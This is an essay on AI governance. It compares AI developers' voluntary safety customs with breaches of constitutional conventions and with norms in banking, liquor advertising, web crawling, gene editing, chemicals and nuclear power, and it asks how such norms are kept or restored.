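Whistleblower protection makes it safer to object but doesn't oblige anyone to act on the objection. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In June 2024, current and former employees of several developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic now promises in its policy that no such agreement will prevent staff from raising safety concerns. Some states have also given whistleblowers legal protection, which a chief executive can't withdraw.

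Investors' money gives them power to restrain an executive, but at OpenAI they have mostly pushed for less restraint. Microsoft helped bring Altman back in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that the nonprofit's control had discouraged potential investors, according to a letter that Obsolete obtained. The restructuring that followed gave investors more of what they wanted, and the Safety and Security Committee kept its power to halt a release largely because two attorneys general insisted on it.

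## What happens to constitutional conventions when an officeholder breaks them?

AI developers' customs are only a few years old, so it is too early to know the consequences of most breaches. Constitutional conventions are much older, and the consequences of several famous breaches are now fairly clear.

### The Lords reject a budget

By 1909, Britain's unelected House of Lords had for generations let the elected House of Commons decide on taxes. The Lords could lawfully reject a budget, but by convention they passed it. That April, the Liberal chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed new taxes on land and high incomes to pay for old-age pensions and warships. The Conservatives, who dominated the Lords, rejected the budget in November by 350 votes to 75.

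The peers' motion declared that they could not consent to the budget until voters had judged it. They did not claim to be free of the convention, but their motion amounted to a new exception, which they could have used against any budget they disliked.

The Liberals lost 123 seats and their majority in the January 1910 election, but they stayed in office with the support of Irish nationalists and Labour. The Lords then passed the budget, exactly a year after Lloyd George had presented it. By then the government wanted to abolish their veto. It won another election in December, and the king promised to appoint enough new peers to outvote the Conservatives if necessary. In August 1911 the Lords gave way by 17 votes.

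Under the Parliament Act 1911, a bill that deals only with money can become law without the Lords' consent after one month. The Act also reduced their veto over most other bills to a delay of about two years, so they lost much more than the power they had misused. Since 1945, a new convention has supplemented the Act, under which the Lords generally do not vote down bills that the governing party promised in its election manifesto.

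### Roosevelt's third term

George Washington left the American presidency after two terms, and for more than 140 years no president served longer, although the Constitution allowed it. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944.

The two-term convention had become less clear before Roosevelt broke it. *How Constitutional Norms Break Down* (Chafetz and Pozen, 2018) notes earlier doubts about whether it applied to presidents who had served part of a predecessor's term or who wanted to return after a break. Even Roosevelt's third term could be defended on the ground that the convention did not apply during an economic crisis with war approaching.

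Voters could have enforced the two-term rule by defeating Roosevelt in 1940, but he won easily. His share of the vote fell from about 61% in 1936 to 55%, and some of that drop may have been a penalty for running again. He died in office in 1945. Two years later, a newly Republican Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. The states finished ratifying it in February 1951, more than ten years after the breach.

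### Three conventions in one Australian crisis

The first convention to fail in Australia in 1975 concerned vacancies in the Senate, the upper house of parliament. When a senator died or resigned, the senator's state chose a replacement, by convention from the same party. That year, two states run by opponents of the Labor government broke the convention. New South Wales replaced one Labor senator with an independent, and Queensland replaced another, Bertie Milliner, who had died in June, with Albert Field, a critic of the Labor prime minister, Gough Whitlam.

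Queensland's choice made it possible for the opposition, led by Malcolm Fraser, to hold up the budget. The opposition held 30 of the 60 Senate seats. If a loyal Labor senator had taken Milliner's place, the vote could have tied at 30 to 30, and tied votes in the Senate fail. Because Field was on leave during a court challenge to his appointment, the opposition could instead win by one vote.

On 16 October, the Senate deferred the budget to force an election. It could legally refuse the government money, but by convention it was not supposed to use that power to bring down a government with a majority in the lower house. Whitlam refused to call the election, and the government was weeks from running out of money.

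Under the third convention, the governor-general, who represents the monarch, normally acts on the prime minister's advice. On 11 November, Sir John Kerr dismissed Whitlam without warning and appointed Fraser, on condition that he advise an election. The Senate passed the budget that afternoon. In December, Fraser's coalition won 91 of the 127 seats in the lower house.

Kerr's defenders argue that a governor-general has reserve powers for this kind of deadlock, and that he let the voters settle it. His critics reply that the government still had some money, so he could have waited, and that he should have warned Whitlam. Many Australians never forgave Kerr, who left office in December 1977.

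One of the three conventions became law in 1977, when voters approved a constitutional amendment, backed by both main parties, requiring states to fill a Senate vacancy with someone from the departing senator's party. The Senate can still lawfully block a budget, but it has not forced out another government this way. Nobody has settled when a governor-general may dismiss a prime minister.

### Five weeks without Parliament

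*Prorogation* ends a session of the British Parliament. Until the next session begins, neither house can debate, pass laws or question ministers. The monarch formally prorogues Parliament on the prime minister's advice. In recent times, the gap between sessions had usually been under ten days.

In August 2019, Boris Johnson advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament for up to 34 days from the second week of September. Britain was due to leave the European Union on 31 October, and most members of the Commons opposed leaving without an agreement. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019), the prorogation removed five of the eight weeks in which Parliament could have sat between its summer break and that date.

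Johnson told his cabinet that he was proroguing Parliament to start a new legislative programme, not because of Brexit. In a handwritten note, he called the September sitting a "rigmarole" and said few sitting days would be lost, because the parties held their annual conferences then. But members of Parliament can vote against a conference break, and during one, unlike during prorogation, committees still meet and ministers still answer written questions.

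Nobody could rely on the Queen to refuse Johnson's advice to suspend Parliament, because monarchs by convention follow the prime minister's advice. That convention protects democracy from the monarch, but it also removes a possible check on the prime minister. The Supreme Court assumed that the convention applied and concluded that Johnson therefore had a duty to consider Parliament's interests as well as his government's.

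All eleven judges ruled against Johnson on 24 September. They relied on the legal principles that Parliament is the supreme lawmaker and that ministers are accountable to it, rather than enforcing the custom of keeping prorogations short. Both principles would fail if a prime minister could suspend Parliament for as long as he liked. A prorogation is therefore unlawful if, without reasonable justification, it prevents Parliament from doing its job.

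The judges looked for any reason why Johnson needed to prorogue Parliament for five weeks and found none. They did not decide whether he had an improper motive. Sir John Major, a former prime minister, had given unchallenged evidence that preparing a new legislative programme typically takes four to six days. The court declared that Parliament had never been prorogued, and members returned the next day.

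Johnson then had Parliament prorogued for an ordinary length of time in October, and won a large majority in an election in December. A 2022 law stops courts from reviewing a decision to dissolve Parliament for an election, but it does not cover prorogation, so the legal limit from 2019 remains.

### Recognising a convention without enforcing it

The Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach in the 1981 Patriation Reference. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wanted the British Parliament to give Canada full control of its constitution and add a charter of rights, but eight of the ten provinces objected. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, the court ruled 7 to 2 that Trudeau could lawfully go ahead, but 6 to 3 that doing so would breach a convention.

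The provinces asked the court to recognise a convention of unanimous consent. The majority found only that a "substantial degree" of consent was necessary, which was vague but easier to support with precedents. Jennings's test allowed the judges to say that a rule existed without having to say that a court would punish anyone for breaking it.

The ruling still sent Trudeau back to negotiate. He reached an agreement with nine provinces that November, and the new constitution took effect in April 1982. It replaced the convention with a written formula, under which most major changes need the consent of seven provinces with at least half the population. Quebec never agreed. Lederman recounts that, ten days before the constitution took effect, Quebec's court of appeal unanimously rejected the province's claim to a veto.

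Trudeau probably gave way partly because he still needed the British Parliament's cooperation to pass his request. A committee there had already warned against passing it without enough provincial support. A finding that he was breaching convention gave British politicians a reason to refuse.

Oliver (2011), in *Constitutional Conventions in the Canadian Courts*, worries about how much authority the finding acquired. Most people treated it as law, and it cut short a political argument about how much consent Canada should require. Oliver thinks courts giving advisory opinions should rule on a convention only if it is clear and well established. Some courts have gone further, such as India's Supreme Court, which in 1993 treated a convention about consulting judges on judicial appointments as binding law.

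### Why do officeholders obey?

In *The Sanction by Which the Conventions of the Constitution Are Enforced*, a chapter of a Victorian textbook on constitutional law, Dicey called this "by far the most perplexing" question of its kind. He answered that someone who breaks a convention will soon have to break the law too. For example, if a government did not summon Parliament for more than a year, the annual laws authorising the army and some taxes would expire, and ministers would soon be keeping soldiers and collecting money illegally.

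This explanation fits the four cases poorly. The UK Supreme Court found in 2019 that the same constraints offered "scant reassurance", since a prime minister can do a lot before the money runs out. When an upper house blocks a budget, the members who blocked it break no law, and the government faces the legal trouble. Roosevelt's third term was also legal.

The historian Peter Hennessy's simpler explanation, the "good chap" theory, is that Britain left many limits on power unwritten because people assumed that anyone who reached high office would understand the rules and choose to follow them. In *Good Chaps No More*, Blick and Hennessy argue that disputes since the 2016 Brexit referendum have exposed flaws in this arrangement that need urgent attention. They later called for a written constitution that would take precedence even over Parliament.

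Prospect's *Has the good chaps theory of government always been a myth* casts doubt on the theory, and the events of 1909 support that doubt. The peers who rejected Lloyd George's budget knew the constitution's traditions as well as anyone, and many came from families that had helped make them. They broke the convention because they thought the stakes were high enough.

Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, in *How Democracies Die* (2018), put more weight on how politicians see their opponents. They define forbearance as not using a legal power to its limit, even when full use would help your side. Politicians can hold back in this way if they regard their rivals as legitimate and expect the same restraint in return. A party that sees its rivals as a threat to the country will find it hard to justify leaving a power unused.

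*Constitutional Hardball* (Tushnet, 2004) describes what happens when politicians abandon that restraint. Constitutional hardball is behaviour that is at least arguably lawful, contradicts settled understandings, and takes place when control of the whole government is at stake. The Australian Senate's refusal to pass the budget meets all three criteria. Johnson's prorogation seemed to meet them until the Supreme Court ruled against it, because three senior English judges had just decided that the courts could not rule on the question.

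When one party plays constitutional hardball, the other is tempted to retaliate. Fishkin and Pozen argue in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* that Republican officeholders have played hardball more often than Democrats since at least the mid-1990s. The more restrained party then has to choose between retaliating, which damages the norms further, and accepting a lasting disadvantage.

*Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball* (Pozen, 2019) suggests removing the opportunity to break the norm instead. For example, legislators in some American states had ignored a norm that they redraw voting districts only at the start of each decade. If a neutral body drew the districts, legislators would not have that power to abuse.

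Redistricting in 2025 showed both the appeal and the limits of leaving a decision to a neutral body. In August, Texas redrew its congressional districts mid-decade to help Republicans win up to five more seats. California had an independent commission, but in November its voters replaced the commission's map through the 2030 election with one meant to win Democrats about as many seats. A neutral body may not last if it binds one party while the other party is free to draw its own maps elsewhere.

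### Open defiance and quiet reinterpretation

Chafetz and Pozen distinguish *destruction*, in which someone openly breaks a norm and it ceases to exist, from *decomposition*, in which people keep claiming to follow a norm while it gradually stops restraining them. Law can also displace a norm, as the Twenty-second Amendment did with the norm that presidents serve no more than two terms.

Officeholders rarely destroy a convention outright, and scholars keep returning to Roosevelt because they have few other clear examples. Most politicians would rather say they are following a rule than admit to breaking it, and they can reinterpret what the rule requires, whom it binds, or when circumstances justify an exception. Senators in the United States once used the filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill by refusing to end debate, only as a last resort. By the early twenty-first century they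 used it routinely, although no single senator had destroyed the norm and both parties still condemned "excessive" use.

Chafetz and Pozen argue that quietly reinterpreting a convention can do more harm than openly defying it. Everyone notices a flagrant breach, so the norm-breaker has to defend it, and opponents can organise protests, retaliate or pass a law. A small change that looks like compliance provokes none of these responses.

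The argument depends on working elections, a strong press and power spread among several institutions. It can also undermine itself, because people who expect a backlash may not bother to join it. And open defiance sometimes works. In 2018, Chafetz and Pozen cited court rulings and a surge in donations to civil society groups as signs that Americans were resisting Donald Trump's breaches. Trump later tried to overturn his defeat in the 2020 election, and voters returned him to office in 2024. These events make open defiance look more dangerous than it did in 2018, though they don't refute Chafetz and Pozen's point about decomposition.

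A norm-breaker's aims matter too. Postema's *Constitutional Norms* distinguishes people who simply depart from a norm, people who want to replace it with a better one, and saboteurs who want to destroy it or the whole system. An attempt to reform a norm calls for an argument about the norm's merits, but such an argument may not stop a saboteur.

### When is a breach justified?

Breaking a convention may be right if the convention is harmful. Before the Civil War, the US House of Representatives refused for several years to consider petitions against slavery. Chafetz and Pozen cite this in arguing that political norms have helped to entrench racism and other injustices. They quote the political theorist Corey Robin, who calls democracy "a permanent project of norm erosion". Ahmed's *A Theory of Constitutional Norms* notes the criticism that scholars of norms value stability above democracy.

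Several of the norm-breakers above had a serious defence. In 1940, Roosevelt's supporters thought an experienced president mattered more than a custom, and the voters agreed. The Lords could say they were asking the public to decide on an unusually radical budget. But norm-breakers are poor judges of their own cases, and both Roosevelt and the peers stood to benefit from the exceptions they made.

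Defenders of conventions reply that someone who has benefited from others' restraint has a duty to show restraint in return. This argument is most persuasive between the parties to a bargain. Chafetz and Pozen point out that outsiders have little moral reason to help preserve a convention that works like a cartel.

### Restored, codified or lost

| Convention | Who paid for the breach? | Time until a new legal rule | What became of it |
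|---|---|---|---|
| The Lords pass budgets | The Lords, who lost their veto | 21 months | Codified |
| Presidents serve two terms | Nobody | 10 years | Codified |
| Australian states replace senators from the same party | Nobody | 27 months | Codified |
| Australia's Senate passes budgets | Nobody | None | Followed since, but still unprotected |
| British prorogations are short | Johnson, in court | 27 days | Restored, with a legal limit |
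| Senators rarely filibuster | Nobody | None | Lost |

Voters did not reliably punish breaches of convention. Roosevelt, Fraser and Johnson all won the next election, and the Conservatives gained more than a hundred seats in January 1910, though not enough to govern. People vote on many issues at once, and a breach is seldom the most important.

The rules that became law were easy to write down. A constitution can state that nobody may be elected president more than twice, but defining how many filibusters are too many is much harder. Turning a convention into law also required someone with both a reason to act and the power to do so. The Liberals and their allies had a majority in the Commons and the king's promise. In Australia, both main parties could imagine losing a senator to the other side's trick.

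Conventions that recovered without legislation did so for different reasons. In Britain, a court set a legal limit quickly enough to undo the breach. The Australian Senate may have shown restraint since 1975 partly because that year was so bitter, or simply because no opposition since has had both the votes and a good chance of winning an election. Public Law for Everyone's *The UK constitution under pressure* (2020) observes that civility between political institutions has always risen and fallen, so some recoveries may have little to do with how anyone responded to the breach.

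These cases can't show how often conventions survive. They are famous partly because they provoked a large response, and historians probably overlook many breaches that nobody challenged.

The Twenty-second Amendment, which codified the two-term convention, was tested more recently. In March 2025, Trump said he was not joking about seeking a third term, but in October he conceded that he was not allowed to run. Under the old convention he could have argued about precedents, as Roosevelt's supporters did. However, the amendment limits how often someone can be *elected* president, and lawyers disagree about whether a former two-term president could return through the vice-presidency.

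By convention, a British prime minister who loses an election resigns. In their latest book, Hennessy and Blick consider what would happen if one refused. According to Public Law for Everyone's *Could it happen here* (2025), they think the king could dismiss a "limpet Prime Minister" only at great risk to the monarchy, and they doubt that the constitution has good alternatives. In PoliticsHome's *Our unwritten constitution leaves us vulnerable to a future authoritarian government*, a retiring member of the Lords describes asking a parliamentary committee to look for such weak points before anyone exploits them.

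### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Parties and voters choose who holds office, and although they make mistakes, they have usually had years to observe the candidates. A new AI developer needs money, computers and skilled staff, but nobody checks whether its founders respect the industry's customs. The good-chap theory is therefore an even weaker basis for trusting AI companies than for trusting governments.

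Competition also spreads a breach faster among companies. A country has one president at a time, so when Roosevelt broke the two-term convention in 1940, nobody else had to decide right away whether to copy him. When a developer skips its tests, several rivals have to decide within months whether to do the same. In the 21 months between the Lords' breach and the Parliament Act, a developer that releases a model every three months would release seven.

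A constitutional amendment binds everyone who could hold the office, whereas a country's law may not apply to a developer abroad. Some breaches in AI also cannot be reversed. British judges could declare that a prorogation had never happened, but no court can recall a dangerous model from everyone who has downloaded it. Rules about releasing such models therefore need to be enforced before a breach, and conventions rarely are.

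The lesson about voters applies well to AI developers' customers, who also weigh many things at once, such as price and how well a model writes code. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract a week after Grok 4 came out without a system card. Customers are unlikely to enforce safety norms unless they can see a breach and it affects them directly.

AI companies have also quietly reinterpreted norms. Google reinterpreted the rule about system cards when it called a public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". Competitor clauses define in advance when a company may make an exception. Chafetz and Pozen's argument may apply even more strongly to AI, because a politician's decisions are usually public, while a developer can shorten its tests without outsiders knowing. Critics who focus on the most brazen company could miss larger changes at companies with better reputations.

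The Canadian case suggests that it would be useful to have an independent body rule on whether a developer had broken an accepted practice, even without the power to punish anyone. When OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the company's framework required more safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, nobody had the authority to settle the question. To have the same effect as the Canadian judges, such a body would need the respect of both sides. Someone whose cooperation the developer needs, such as a large customer or an insurer, would also have to be willing to act on its findings.

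It should also be able to find that a practice isn't worth keeping. If established developers agreed to share the most capable models only with one another and their biggest customers, the arrangement would look a lot like a cartel, even if they called it staged access. A newcomer that refused to take part might benefit the public, provided it had some other way to keep dangerous abilities from criminals.

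## What happened in other industries when one firm broke the custom?

Customs in banking, liquor advertising and web publishing gave way after companies broke them. Geneticists and nuclear operators have mostly kept theirs.

### Morgan Stanley backs a hostile bid

In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, usually by offering shareholders more than the market price for their shares. Until 1974, the leading American investment banks would not help anyone do this. They made their money selling shares and bonds for large corporations, and helping a buyer take over one against its managers' wishes might have driven the others away.

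Hostile bids were not new. John Armour and Brian Cheffins counted 36 between 1944 and 1955 (*The Origins of the Market for Corporate Control*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013). So the banks' custom didn't prevent hostile takeovers, but it helped keep them disreputable.

In July 1974, Morgan Stanley, perhaps the most prestigious of the banks, advised the Canadian nickel producer Inco on a hostile bid for ESB, a battery maker in Philadelphia. According to Mattera's *Morgan Stanley*, the bank had avoided mergers and acquisitions until that decade. Inco first offered $28 a share. ESB hired Goldman Sachs and found a friendlier buyer, United Aircraft, but Inco won the auction at $41, 46% more. The battery business did badly and Inco later got rid of it. Morgan Stanley still had its fee and a new line of work, so its reward didn't depend on whether the takeover was a good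 idea.

Other leading banks soon began advising hostile bidders too. Refusing no longer protected their clients, since any bidder could now find a respectable adviser. In 1975 United Aircraft, by then renamed United Technologies, launched a hostile bid of its own for Otis Elevator.

Goldman Sachs kept to the custom much longer. In *Goldman Sachs*, Celarier describes the bank's reputation for refusing hostile bidders, particularly in the 1980s, and asks why it later joined three hostile bids in one year. The refusal had probably been good for business, because a company that feared a raid would want a bank that never worked for raiders. A firm can profit from keeping a custom its rivals have dropped if customers value the custom and can see that the firm still follows it.

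Hirsch (1986), in *From Ambushes to Golden Parachutes*, calls the hostile takeover a "deviant innovation" and divides its spread into three eras, each with its own slang. The slang made the loss of status easier to bear for executives whose companies had new owners. So did "golden parachutes", large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover. These payments also gave executives less reason to defend the custom against hostile takeovers that had protected them.

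Regulators did not try to restore the old custom. John Shad, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for most of the 1980s, tolerated hostile offers, according to the SEC Historical Society, although in 1983 he set up a committee to study them. Companies defended themselves with devices such as the "poison pill", which makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive. Delaware's highest court upheld the pill in 1985. *The 1980s Takeover Era and Lipton's Stockholder Rights Plan*, from the Lipton Archive, a site devoted to the pill's inventor, blames hostile buyers for loading companies with debt and closing plants. But ESB's shareholders did well out of the auction, and fear of a takeover can discipline bad managers, so it is debatable whether the public lost anything when the custom ended.

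### Seagram advertises whisky on television

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, according to the Minnesota Daily. No law required this. The Cato Institute describes the radio ban as a concession to people angry about the repeal of Prohibition. Brewers and winemakers, whom those people disliked less, saw no need for a similar concession.

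The distillers' restraint therefore helped competitors who had never agreed to it. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, nearly three times what distillers spent on all advertising, according to distillers' trade council figures in the Los Angeles Times (1997). Spirits sales had been falling for 15 years, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* suggests this decline as a motive for Seagram's plan to advertise liquor on television.

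Seagram broke the ban in small steps. In March 1996 it advertised Crown Royal whisky during a little-watched equestrian event on cable television. In June it ran the same advertisement on an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas, and received about 100 calls with mixed opinions. It then moved on to more stations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reports. By starting where few people were watching, Seagram could gauge the backlash before committing much money. It argued publicly that the ban penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996).

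On 7 November 1996, five months after the Corpus Christi advertisement, the trade council ended the ban for everyone instead of condemning or expelling Seagram. Seagram was one of the biggest distillers, and the others had been losing sales too. By April 1998, Seagram's advertisements had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). VinePair, a drinks website, credits the publicity with double-digit sales growth. Many things affect whisky sales, but rivals who believed the publicity had raised Seagram's had a good reason to advertise too.

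The government could do little except complain. President Clinton asked the distillers in June 1996 to keep the ban, and Seagram ignored him. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had no jurisdiction over liquor advertising, but it licensed the television stations. The Los Angeles Times' *TV Regulators Are Focusing on Liquor Ads by Seagram* quotes a sales executive at one station as saying, "They control the whole thing." In April 1997 Clinton urged the FCC to study the effects on children and told distillers, "It should not require a Federal action." The commissioners deadlocked that July over whether to hold an inquiry.

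The national television networks had their own custom of refusing liquor advertisements, and it lasted longer than the distillers' custom. NBC broke it in December 2001 but gave up the following March, after criticism from doctors and threats of congressional hearings. By then more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes had accepted such advertisements, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC halts liquor ad plan*. So a custom among the companies that carry a product's advertisements can outlast the custom among those that make the product. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be cloud providers refusing to sell access to untested models.

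The distillers replaced their ban with a narrower rule. In 2003 their council began requiring that at least 70% of an advertisement's audience be old enough to drink.

### AI companies and robots.txt

A *crawler* is a program that downloads web pages automatically. Since 1994, website owners have been able to use a public file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should leave alone. The file is only a request and cannot stop a crawler.

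For years, robots.txt suited both websites and search engines. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) notes that all the major search engines respected the file. This saved websites from overload and gave them less reason to obstruct well-behaved crawlers. Search engines also sent visitors to the sites. An AI company may not, because a chatbot that has learned from an article can satisfy people who would otherwise have read it.

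Website owners responded by forbidding more crawling. Longpre and colleagues studied the sites behind three large collections of training text. Of the text from the largest and best-maintained sites, the share held by sites that completely barred at least one AI-related crawler rose from less than 3% in April 2023 to between 20% and 33% a year later. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only about 9% of misinformation sites barred one.

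The share of sites that bar AI training crawlers varies greatly with the type of site. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) found that 21.5% of 4,468 robots.txt files barred GPTBot, OpenAI's training-data crawler, on 30 November 2026, up from 12.8% of a slightly smaller sample eight weeks earlier. The jump may mean that a few hosting companies changed many files at once. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18 of 569 startups' websites (3.2%) barred a training crawler on 7 October. Startups mostly publish marketing material, which they want as many people as possible to find.

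It is harder to measure whether crawlers obey. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) put progressively stricter robots.txt files on a busy university website, each for two weeks. Average compliance was 62% with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, 31% with a request to stay within one folder and 26% with a request to stay away completely. The drop exaggerates how much crawlers resist strict rules, because many already waited 30 seconds before being asked. Compliance also varied widely between companies.

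| Crawler | Company | Promised to obey? | Stayed within one folder | Stayed away completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

Some of the violations may have been accidental. Kim and colleagues found that AI assistants and AI search crawlers seldom rechecked the file, so they could have been following an old version.

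Other breaches are harder to excuse. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, documented that Perplexity, an AI search company, was fetching pages from sites that had barred its named crawler. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Perplexity used undeclared crawlers and kept changing the networks they came from.

OpenAI openly made an exception for ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. In December 2025 OpenAI removed a statement that this fetcher complied with robots.txt, and it now says the rules may not apply because a person began the request. PPC Land (2026) reports that Perplexity takes the same position and that Google announced a similar exception in March 2026, while Anthropic says all its crawlers obey the file. As with the filibuster, the companies making exceptions reinterpreted what the custom covered without having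 to renounce it.

Violations of robots.txt have grown, according to TollBit, which helps websites charge AI companies. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. For the first half of 2026, TollBit reported that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers had reached forbidden pages on European sites. These figures count different things, so they don't show that violations have levelled off. ChatGPT-User, which had obeyed the university's complete ban a year earlier, reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had barred it by name.

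TollBit profits if publishers conclude that robots.txt doesn't work, but its findings about ChatGPT-User fit OpenAI's documentation. AI bot traffic also grew from one visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025 to one for every 31 by the end, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

Website owners are now blocking AI crawlers rather than just asking them to stay away. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers and AI agents by default on new customers' pages that carry advertisements, and more than 20% of web domains use its network. By SEOmator's count, websites refused 13% of AI bots' requests in November. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* calls its tools "far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt", which is plausible, though Cloudflare has an interest in saying so because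 it sells the tools.

Some of the harm falls on publishers and researchers. PPC Land cites a study by Rutgers and Wharton researchers in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Longpre and colleagues warn that restrictions on crawling will also hurt academic and non-commercial research.

### He Jiankui edits human embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to protect them from HIV. Such changes are *heritable*, meaning the girls can pass them on to their children. Scientists had broadly agreed not to do this. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 had said that doing so would be irresponsible until researchers resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

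He Jiankui seems to have expected fame, but more than 120 Chinese scientists condemned his experiment within days, and his university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China amended its criminal law to specifically cover implanting gene-edited embryos.

Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, was the only scientist who publicly proposed to follow He Jiankui soon afterwards. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and Rebrikov did not go ahead. By late 2025 nobody else had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby. This is decent evidence that the norm survived, though a clinic that knew about He's punishment would keep such a birth secret.

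Critics readily condemned He once they knew what he had done, but the failure came earlier. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and one of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement. Mello objected in a private email to He but did not alert the public. The email did not stop He, and scientists who disapproved of the experiment had no obvious place to report it.

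The law and the market both supported the norm. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, and none explicitly permitted it. Laboratories also had little to gain commercially from copying He Jiankui, because embryo screening already lets most couples avoid passing on a serious genetic disease. The commercial incentive may be growing. In October 2025 an American startup called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to research whether embryo editing could be made safe. A company with investors has more to gain from being first than He's academic colleagues did.

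### Responsible Care and membership without sanctions

Responsible Care is a test case for whether companies keep a shared promise when nobody punishes them for breaking it. The American chemical industry's main trade association created the programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry, not just Union Carbide. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

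Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. The association, whose approach a board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled anyone for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with non-members, using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. The records covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

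King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and line of business. For example, a plant that emitted 130 units would be relatively dirty if similar plants of the same size typically emitted 100. They tracked these gaps each year to see whether members were cleaning up faster than comparable firms.

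King and Lenox found that firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with itself over time, but that test is weak because it relies only on firms that joined or left. None of their methods showed that membership made firms improve faster.

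The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1989, while members continued at about their previous rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. Membership could also act as a "smoke screen", since outsiders can't easily tell a diligent member from a lazy one if both have signed the same code. For the same reason, customers can learn little about an AI developer from its signature on the Seoul pledge.

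King and Lenox measured routine emissions because accidents such as Bhopal, which prompted the programme, are too rare to measure. Members may have reduced their risk of a disaster without reducing their emissions, and the study would have missed it. Anyone who tries to measure whether AI safety practices prevent catastrophes will have the same difficulty.

The trade association later required outside auditors to certify its members. King argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that self-regulation programmes work better when they have such checks and when activists or regulators can put pressure on members.

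### Nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear operators also organised after an accident, but their programme included sanctions. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), comes from the industry's view of its situation. A second serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country, so a well-run company had a selfish reason to care about a badly run one, even a thousand miles away.

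Every couple of years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other operators. It grades each plant but does not publish the grades. Chief executives did learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, where a poor grade was humiliating. INPO also shares its evaluations with the industry's insurer, so a poor evaluation can cost a plant's owner money.

Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, tested the system in the 1980s. INPO had warned its owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its recovery plans, and its top executives soon left.

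Pressure from other nuclear operators had not worked until the regulator acted. King and Lenox report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has twice chosen to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely needs to involve the NRC, because every operator knows that INPO could do so.

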